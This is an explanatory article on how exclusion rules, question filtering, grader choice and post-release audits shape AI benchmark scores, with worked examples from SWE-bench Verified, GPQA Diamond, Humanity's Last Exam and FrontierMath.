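# Reporting Exclusion Criteria and Grader Reliability in AI Evaluations

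## How an AI evaluation turns questions into a score

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. The evaluator gives the system an input, judges the output by a rule, repeats this over many inputs and reports a number, such as the share of questions the system answered correctly. Developers, buyers and governments use these numbers to learn what a system can do and how it might cause harm. Each number depends on which questions somebody chose to count and on who or what judged the answers.

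Either choice can change the score substantially. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% if a weaker model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% if each refusal counted as a failure.

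### Benchmarks, red-team evaluations and system cards

An item is one question, task or prompt, together with the rule for scoring the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that different evaluators can run on different models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one. People in the industry usually use "evals" to mean benchmarks, though some use the word for any systematic test.

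In a red-team evaluation, human testers or automated agents try to make a system do something it should not, such as give instructions for building a weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red-teaming as dynamic and adversarial, whereas a benchmark has fixed inputs. Testers can adjust each attempt based on the last one. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides produced the unwanted behaviour. Attempts are harder to count than benchmark items because testers devise them as they go, and someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. Readers also have no fixed list, as they would with a benchmark, to check whether any are missing.

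Developers publish many of their results in a document that accompanies a new model, called a system card, model card or model report. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 among those that describe red-team work. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

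### One question's path to the score

Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides a benchmark evaluation into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A single question goes through more steps than that, and the first comes before the evaluator has picked the benchmark.

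The first step is to write or collect the questions. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included items their makers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items that a language model generated. Many used more than one of these sources. In 46.2% of the benchmarks, the makers also selected items from a larger pool by stated rules.

Reviewers then check that the question is clear and the stored answer is correct. The test in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is whether two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on an answer. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader, to prove that the task is solvable and the grader works.

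Next, the evaluator runs the question on a model. For GPQA Diamond, the evaluator puts each question and its four possible answers inside a prompt that explains how to respond. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compares four software packages in *Why benchmarking is hard* and finds different prompts or settings in each. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model, gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, although with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. Tests of agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, depend more on the setup. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

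Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, evaluators often run several trials per question. A grader judges each answer, and the evaluator then adds up the verdicts.

### The three kinds of grader

Automatic tests are the most common type of grader. For a GPQA Diamond question, a short program finds the letter the model chose and compares it with the stored letter. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software faults, the grader runs the software's test suite, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. Exact matching of some kind appears in 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. It costs little and gives repeatable results, but it can reject a good answer because of its format. On CORE-Bench, Anthropic found that a grader marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…".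 Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on that benchmark, then 95% after a researcher fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. The published account does not separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the 53-point increase came from fixing the grading.

People can judge work that has no single correct answer. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, an expert compares the model's work with a human professional's and picks the better one or declares a tie. The model scores 1 if the expert prefers its work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Expert time is expensive, and only 13.0% of the benchmarks in the review use human ratings.

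A model grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, is a second AI model that reads the answer and decides whether it is right. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses one. If the stored answer were "Marie Curie" and a model wrote "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", exact matching would mark it wrong, but a competent model grader would recognise that both names refer to the same person. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 17.1% use a model grader for at least part of their scoring. A model grader may give a different verdict if it grades the same answer twice, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can noticeably change the score. The standard advice is to check a sample of the grader's verdicts against human ones.

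### The denominator

The arithmetic at the end is simple:

score = successes ÷ items counted

A score's denominator is the number of items counted. An exclusion leaves an item, an answer, a run or a grader's rating out of the reported result, and an exclusion criterion is the stated rule for doing so. If a model succeeds on 60 of 100 items, its score is 60%. If the evaluator excludes ten of the items the model failed, the same 60 successes give a score of 66.7%.

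What an exclusion does depends on how the model performed on the items that went:

| Ten items left out of 100 | Successes | Items counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 100 kept) | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Ten failures | 60 | 90 | 66.7% |
| Six successes and four failures | 54 | 90 | 60% |
| Ten successes | 50 | 90 | 55.6% |

Leaving items out raises the score whenever the model's success rate on them was lower than its overall rate. So when a developer discloses that ten items are missing, readers also need to know how the model did on them or, if it never attempted them, why not.

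When an evaluation repeats trials, evaluators must also choose what counts as a success. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials. Its chance of passing all three of three trials is about 42%, and its chance of passing at least one is about 98%. All three figures are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is.

### Where an item can leave the count

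Questions drop out at every stage, mostly for sensible reasons:

- While building a benchmark, its makers filter out questions that are too easy, unclear or off the subject.
- After release, users find questions with wrong answers or missing information. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) presents a method that looks for unusual statistical patterns in models' responses and flags suspect questions for experts to review.
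- Before the final run, evaluators set some items aside for practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, suggests as a starting point using 70–80% of items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the other 20–30% for the reported score.
- During the run, software breaks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with its infrastructure.
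- The model refuses to answer, or a safety filter blocks the request before the model sees it.
- An answer looks memorised from training data, or the model found the solution online.
- In a red-team evaluation, the evaluator decides that some attempts do not qualify.
- At grading, people disagree about an answer, or the evaluator discards the ratings of an unreliable grader.

When done properly, setting items aside for practice happens before anyone has seen a final result, so the result cannot influence it. Most of the other decisions can be made before or after seeing results. For example, an evaluator can write down in advance that a crashed run counts as a failure, or can decide after seeing which runs crashed.

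### Rules fixed in advance and rules chosen afterwards

Psychologists worked through this problem before AI evaluators did. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked at how about 30 articles in one journal treated suspiciously short reaction times. Some researchers discarded anything under 100 milliseconds, others anything under 150, 200 or 300. Because each cut-off is defensible, a researcher can choose the one that gives the result they want and sincerely believe it was the right one. Simmons and his colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect to see how much such freedom matters. The conventional standard allows a false finding 5% of the time. A researcher who ran three experimental conditions and was free to report all three or any two got a false finding 12.6% of the time. Combining this with three other common freedoms raised the rate to 60.7%.

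A result can be misleading even if the researcher runs only one analysis and hides nothing. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain this with some notation in *The garden of forking paths*. Let y be the data, φ the choices made in analysing them (including what to exclude), and T the result. If the researcher fixes the choices first, the result is T(y; φ). If the choices depend on the data, it is T(y; φ(y)). In the second case, the result can be misleading because different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis.

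The same thing can happen with a benchmark. In an invented example, 10 of the 100 questions are ambiguous, but nobody has noticed. A model gets 54 of the other 90 right, which is 60%. If it gets two of the ambiguous questions right, its score on all 100 is 56%. The disappointed evaluator reads through the failures, finds the ambiguous questions and removes all ten, which raises the score to 60%. If the model instead gets nine of them right, it scores 63%, and the evaluator sees nothing wrong and keeps the questions. Either decision looks reasonable, but this evaluator reports 60% or 63% and never 56%, so the average over many such evaluations would be too high.

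Evaluators look harder at failures than at passes. Anthropic advises that if a capable model fails a task every time over many trials, the task is probably broken. This is good advice, but a task that every model passes may also have a faulty grader, and evaluators are less likely to check it.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of exclusion they are looking at. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes papers that tested a method on only some of the archive's data sets without explaining the selection. To show the danger, the archive's maintainers made a deliberately worthless method look good by reporting its accurate results on twenty data sets they had chosen.

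The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and exclusion criteria before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for AI evaluations. However, it is harder to enforce there than in a laboratory. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that in research that uses language models, anyone can run a released model immediately, look at the output and revise the analysis. The date on a plan is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had not already seen the results. The paper proposes that researchers commit to an analysis before the model that will carry it out is released.

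A complete ban on later exclusions wouldn't make sense either, because some faults only come to light when the grader rejects a model's correct answer, and there is no benefit in keeping a question whose stored answer is wrong. Simmons and colleagues accept that some data have to be removed, but ask researchers who remove observations to also report the result with those observations included. Recomputing a result under another reasonable rule, to see whether the conclusion holds, is a form of sensitivity analysis. For a benchmark, this often takes almost no extra work, since the evaluator already has the answers.

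Grader agreement also affects whether a score can be reproduced. If two graders would give different verdicts on ten of 100 answers, the choice of grader alone could change the score by as much as ten points. Disagreement is also a common reason for excluding questions, because a question that experts can't agree on looks like a bad one. An evaluator who drops these questions will report higher agreement among graders, but the score will cover only the cases that were easy to judge.

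## Filtering questions while a benchmark is being built

Benchmark makers usually collect more questions than they publish. They drop questions that reviewers flag as faulty, questions on which experts disagree, questions that some or all current models already solve, and questions that fail to separate strong models from weak ones. Each filter has a good reason behind it, but each also biases the benchmark, and someone who sees only the published questions can't tell by how much.

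### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has one of the best-documented filters. The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the code change that fixed it and the tests the developers wrote for that change. An agent sees the issue and the project's code but not the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives three reasons why the original SWE-bench underestimated what models could do. Some issues were too vague, some tests rejected valid repairs, and the software environment sometimes failed to set up properly, so tests failed whatever the agent wrote. In one task, a user reports that the library scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires the repaired code to give a deprecation warning with specific wording. The developers had agreed on that wording in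 a discussion the agent can't see, so the agent could fix the fault sensibly and still fail the test.

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks themselves and used these to test each developer before letting them take part. Three developers then judged each task on whether the issue was specific enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They rated each criterion from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. They could also report any other major fault.

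For each point, OpenAI took the highest of the three labels, so one developer's 2 was enough to remove a task. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. From these, it kept as many as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

With the best open-source scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The filter could have caused this rise by removing impossible tasks or by removing hard but solvable ones. It did remove many long tasks. The developers had estimated that 22.2% of the sampled tasks would take an hour or more to repair, but only 45 of the final 500 (9%) were that long. If the final set includes every long task that passed the filter, about 12% of the long tasks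 passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

OpenAI therefore compared results within each difficulty level. If the new set just had more easy tasks, the average would rise but the success rate at each level would stay the same. That is roughly what OpenAI saw with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and deliberately easier subset. With SWE-bench Verified, the success rate also rose within levels, as expected if the filter removed impossible tasks from every level. This is good evidence for the two easiest levels, which contain most of the tasks, but weaker for the long tasks because few remain. The levels are also broad, so the filter could still have favoured the easier tasks within each one.

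OpenAI's figures also suggest that the filter removed some tasks that GPT-4o could solve. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full SWE-bench. If it had failed every removed task, all its successes would be among the 31.7% of tasks that survived, and it would have scored about 50% on them. It scored 33.2%, which implies that roughly a third of its original successes were on removed tasks. This is only an estimate, because the 16% comes from the full benchmark and the final 500 tasks are not a purely random draw from the survivors. OpenAI says the filter was probably "overzealous", but accepts this in exchange for confidence in the remaining tasks.

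### One flag or a majority

The rule for combining reviewers' labels can matter as much as the reviewers' skill. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound tasks, independently of one another. The chance that none of them flags a given sound task is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so removing every task with at least one flag discards 27.1% of the sound tasks. Removing only the tasks flagged by at least two reviewers discards 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

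The stricter rule does catch more faults. If each reviewer also notices 70% of the truly faulty tasks, the rules compare as follows:

| Flags needed to remove a task | Sound tasks lost | Faulty tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 97.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34.3% |

In a pool of 500 sound and 500 faulty tasks, the one-flag rule would leave about 365 sound tasks and 14 faulty ones. A majority rule would leave 486 sound tasks but 108 faulty ones. A benchmark maker with plenty of spare tasks might reasonably choose the one-flag rule.

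Reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, though. A terse issue may look vague to all three, and a long, complicated task gives each of them more to object to. When reviewers make the same mistakes, the one-flag rule discards less than 27.1% of the sound tasks and the majority rule discards more than 2.8%. But OpenAI's developers judged each task on two points. If they wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks on each point, and all six judgements were independent, the one-flag rule would discard 46.9% of the sound tasks.

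OpenAI published the developers' labels, so anyone can rebuild the set under a majority rule and see how the scores change. Even a strict rule can't filter out faults that no reviewer notices, and later audits found flaws in some of the 500 tasks.

### Questions that experts agree on

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions in GPQA Diamond, and other people then tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question entered Diamond only if two independent experts both answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got it wrong. This filter kept 198 of the 448 questions in the main set.

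If two experts independently reach the stored answer, it is probably right. But an expert can get a sound question wrong because it is hard. Experts answered 65% of the wider set correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. If two experts each had an independent 74% chance of answering any sound question correctly, both would be right on only about 55% of sound questions. The rule therefore removes many sound but difficult questions along with the faulty ones.

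The selection also affects how a model compares with people. Keeping questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong widens the gap between the two groups' scores. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports human scores on Diamond of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports the same figures for the wider set. A model that scores 70% on Diamond may not have beaten the experts, since they should score higher than 65% on the selected questions.

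### Questions that current models fail

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once they all score near 100%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Humanity's Last Exam* by accepting only questions that leading models failed. Contributors tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

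The paper's main text gives a different rule for multiple-choice questions: the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. If one of four models picks the right answer from five options, the average is 25%, which is better than the 20% expected from guessing, so the question would fail this rule but pass the other.

More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Expert reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, according to the later journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organisers released 2,500 publicly and kept others private. Both versions of the paper describe the resulting low scores as "partially by design".

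Removing questions that a particular model solves makes the benchmark unfair to that model. In a hypothetical example, models A and B each solve 60 of 100 questions, including 40 that both solve. The benchmark's makers remove every question that A solves. Of the 40 left, A has solved none and B has solved 20, so B leads by 50 percentage points although the two scored the same on the full set.

In practice A would score a little above zero, because a model can fail a question once and solve it the next time. The models in the Humanity's Last Exam filter did so too. These are the scores that Phan and colleagues report on the questions without images:

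| Model | Used in the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

Grok 2 was not used in the filter and still did not score well. The scores of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 leads by 0.7 points, but contributors had discarded the exact-answer questions that o1 solved and did not filter against DeepSeek-R1, so the order might have been different on an unfiltered set. The filter's effect matters less for newer models, which were not used in it and score much higher.

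In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language benchmarks with an algorithm called AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the "adversary". AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that enough of them get right, and repeats. On MNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

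The models' ranking also changed depending on which adversary filtered the questions, and a model scored much lower when it shared its pretrained base with the adversary. Some of the ranking changes are probably noise, because a few answers can reorder the models when they all score between 35% and 45%. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same disadvantage in two benchmarks whose questions people had written to defeat particular models. They urge researchers to consider these effects when comparing models, but they don't reject the method.

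AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A filter that keeps the questions models fail also tends to keep faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the stored answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong stored answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

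Human reviewers have to find these faults, but those for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of audits before release, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, but it rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so the apparent number of faults depends on how reviewers' judgments are combined.

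### Questions that every model solves

Removing a question that all the tested models solved lowers their scores and widens the gaps between them. It cannot change their order, because each model loses one success and one item.

Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*) used this filter for a test of whether models know the basics of early reading in Kiswahili and English. They ran ten models on 307 Kiswahili and 377 English questions and dropped the ones that all ten solved, which were 85 in Kiswahili and 217 in English. They then trimmed the remaining questions based on difficulty, how well they separated models and balance across topics, which left 150 in Kiswahili and 140 in English. Human reviewers later removed a few more.

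The models ranked in the same order before and after selection in both languages. Removing the questions that all ten models solved could not have changed the order. The further trimming could have changed it but didn't, perhaps because the panel covered a wide range of ability. Lelièvre and colleagues also repeated the selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of models each time. On average, a selected question was chosen again in about 90% of the runs, so the selection did not depend much on any two models.

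Removing the questions that every model solved lowers the scores and widens the gaps between them, but doesn't change the ranking. A model that solved 340 of the 377 English questions would score 90%, and one that solved 324 would score 86%. Without the 217 questions that every model solved, they would score 77% and 67%, which widens the gap from four points to ten.

The filter can also distort comparisons between languages, because it removed 58% of the English questions and only 28% of the Kiswahili ones. On the final sets, the small model Qwen3.5 9B scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili, a gap of 40 points. If it had solved every question that the panel solved, and done as well on the other discarded questions as on those that remained, it would have scored about 96% in English and 65% in Kiswahili on the full pools, narrowing the gap to 31 points.

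The filtering also reduced coverage. The selected Kiswahili set has no questions from the earliest grade, and the section on pragmatics and discourse lost 80% of its questions. If a new model fails at something that was easy for all ten panel models, the benchmark will no longer show it.

### Questions that don't need the picture

A filter can affect some benchmarks far more than others. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) cleaned 43 benchmarks for models that read both images and text. It removed questions that all 30 of its models solved, and "blind-solvable" questions, on which a group of models averaged at least two-thirds of the marks without seeing the image. The first filter caught 42,747 questions and the second caught 84,416, with 11,247 caught by both. Together they removed 115,916 of the 386,324 questions, or 30%.

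The share of questions removed varied widely around that average. Fourteen benchmarks lost no questions, while ScienceQA lost 78.3% of its questions. One large benchmark, VQAv2, accounts for about 65% of all removals. Eight benchmarks had too few usable results without images, so Ok and colleagues applied only the all-correct filter to them.

The blind-solvability filter is reasonable, since a question that a model can answer from the text alone is a poor test of its vision. But the filter can also remove questions that a model merely guessed correctly. It removed exactly half of the 9,000 questions in POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, and half the correct answers are "yes". One likely explanation is that models without a picture nearly always gave the same answer, and the filter removed every question for which that answer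 was correct. If so, the remaining questions all have the opposite answer, and a model could get full marks by repeating it.

Unlike the all-correct filter, this one can change the order of models, because it removes more correct answers from models that are good at guessing from text. Ok and colleagues don't report a ranking comparison for the cleaning step alone. Their rank correlation of 0.959, where 1 would mean an identical order, compares the cleaned questions with their final, much smaller suite, so it doesn't measure the effect of cleaning.

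They kept questions that every model failed, because future models may solve them. Lelièvre and colleagues also kept such questions, but sent them to a human reviewer. Human review seems safer, because Anthropic warns that a task no capable model ever passes is probably broken.

### Questions that don't separate models

An item discriminates well if strong models tend to solve it and weak models tend to fail it. A simpler measure is the variance of the models' results on the item, which is p(1 − p) if a share p of the models solve it. The variance is 0.25 when half of them solve it, about 0.05 when 95% do, and zero when all or none do.

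Selecting questions this way can save a great deal of computing. Ok and colleagues combined variance with a measure of how much each question depends on its image, and also cut the number of subject categories. Their final suite has 9,377 questions, less than 3% of the original. But the questions that best separate one group of models may not suit another. When Ok and colleagues used half of their models to choose the questions and ranked the other half, the average correlation fell to 0.892. The method also tends to discard questions that most current models fail, which may be the most useful later, so they released a separate set of 1,653 hard questions.

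Low discrimination can indicate that a question has a wrong answer in the key, is ambiguous, or tests something different from the rest of the benchmark. Many discrimination filters rely on item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The common versions assume that a single underlying ability explains the results on all the questions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used such a model on capability and safety benchmarks, and warn that this assumption probably fails for some of them. They treat a poor fit as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that a benchmark is invalid. The same caution makes sense for single questions. If a mathematics benchmark has a few geometry questions and some strong models are weak at geometry, a filter may remove those questions even though they are informative about geometry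 skill.

A subset of questions that reproduces the full benchmark's ranking isn't necessarily more useful. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, using results from more than 4,000 models. They ranked the models by helpfulness and honesty using reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, and checked how often benchmark scores put a pair of models in the same order. For the largest models and one measure of helpfulness, the full set of questions agreed with the preferences on 54.2% of pairs. Two methods that pick out the most informative questions, metabench and tinyBenchmarks, reached 56.4% and 54.0%. Agreement rose to 77.8% when each question was instead given a weight learned from the preference rankings of other models. The preferences were simulated, so this doesn't show which models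 people would choose, but the same answers produced a very different ranking when the questions were weighted differently.

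## Correcting and removing flawed questions after release

Some faults get past every reviewer and are found only after people have used a benchmark for months. To audit a benchmark for these faults, an auditor picks items, checks them against some standard of fairness and decides what to do with the flawed ones. These choices affect how many faults the audit finds and how much scores change afterwards.

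### How an audit works

Careful review takes a lot of work, so auditors rarely give every item the same attention. They can check a random sample to estimate how common faults are across the whole benchmark. They can focus on the items that models fail, where they expect more faults. Or they can run an automatic filter over every item and have people review only the ones it flags.

The reviewers also need a way to tell a faulty item from a hard one. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) imagine giving only the task's instructions to five competent developers in the field. If most of them would produce something the tests reject, the task is faulty. A very difficult task is not faulty if its instructions are clear, and neither is a vague one if any specialist would know the usual approach. The fault is minor if a developer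 could work out what the tests require with some investigation, and major if no amount of expertise would help.

Maintainers can then repair the item, remove it, or leave it in and warn people about it. A repair can change the question, the stored answer, the grader or the software around them. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, relied on a YouTube video that could disappear. The maintainers proposed putting a copy of the video in the task's files.

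### Auditing the tasks a model fails

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, which had already passed the 2024 filter.

The auditors picked 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

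| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one reported fault, but the tests also cover two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.

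The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* instead reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That would be 297 tasks, more than twice as many as the engineers reviewed.

### What an audit of failures misses

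An auditor who reviews only failures will find tests that reject correct answers but will miss tests that accept wrong ones, because those answers count as passes. The two main faults that OpenAI's audit found both make a task unfairly hard to pass. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, or about 26, had tests too weak to reject some wrong answers.

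Correcting only one of these faults pushes scores up. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks. The tests have wrongly rejected 30 of its correct answers and wrongly accepted 30 incorrect ones, so the errors cancel out and the score of 70% happens to be right. The score after an audit depends on which faults the auditor finds and how they deal with them:

| What the auditor does | Passes | Tasks | Score |
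|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 350 | 500 | 70% |
| Repairs the 30 wrong rejections | 380 | 500 | 76% |
| Removes the 30 wrong rejections | 350 | 470 | 74.5% |
| Repairs both faults | 350 | 500 | 70% |
| Removes both faults | 320 | 440 | 72.7% |

An auditor who repairs only the wrong rejections makes an accurate score six points too high, even though every repair is correct. Removing all the tasks with either fault also raises the score slightly, because the model had really solved only half of those 60 tasks.

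Even so, it makes sense to start by reviewing failures when models are near the top of a benchmark. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, they would make up about 85% of its failures, and it could genuinely improve on only about 14 tasks. The 26 tasks with weak tests could make up at most about 6% of its passes. Reviewing failures will therefore turn up more faults per hour, and those faults do more to hide further progress.

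Real models do pass some faulty tasks, though. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible, and took this as a sign that the model had been trained on the solutions.

It is reasonable to check failed tasks first, but that doesn't justify publishing a corrected score when nobody has checked the passed tasks. An auditor could also check a random sample of, say, 50 passed tasks and report how many have weak tests.

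The choice of model also affects which flawed tasks enter the sample. If o3 reliably passed a task but the tests unfairly rejected another model's solution, the task stayed out of the sample. Repairs based on that sample would help o3 and models that fail in similar ways more than other models. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, rather than rescoring models.

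### Letting a filter choose the tasks

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

Those 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied how models had failed. The agents repeated these checks several times, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

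The other 445 tasks did not get the deeper review, and all of them count as sound in both percentages. If 5% of them were broken, that would add about 22 tasks and raise the engineers' figure to about 37%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would show how many the filter misses.

OpenAI also reports a 74% overlap between the two reviews. This is how often the engineers' judgments matched the agents' on the fault categories that the agents flagged, not the share of tasks on which the two reviews agreed. It excludes faults that only the engineers noticed, and they tended to notice more than the agents did. The engineers had to form their own view first, but they could then consult the automated analysis before choosing a label.

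Some of the disagreement may come from the categories. If a test checks for something the description doesn't mention, a reviewer can blame either the test or the description. In February, OpenAI called this a fault in the tests, but by July it had renamed the category "underspecified prompts".

The reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30 tasks). The February audit had no separate category for this fault. The filter could find some of these tasks because it examined the tests themselves instead of selecting tasks only because a model had failed them.

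A model can pass a broken task. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed what the tests checked for, or because it had seen the solution. Its score on the sound tasks alone could be anything from 70%, if it passed all 249 broken tasks, to 100%, if it passed only 105. We therefore can't tell from the number of broken tasks whether the model's score is too high or too low.

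OpenAI responded by warning developers to examine their SWE-Bench Pro results carefully. It also withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, about five months after making it.

### When reviewers miss the errors

Random sampling avoids the bias of reviewing only failures, but it doesn't help if the reviewers can't spot the errors. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a full human review still to come. After the human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gave the figure as 42%.

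Version 2 came out on 12 June 2026. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, but only five of the 128 faulty problems in the lower tiers, possibly because harder problems are more difficult to repair.

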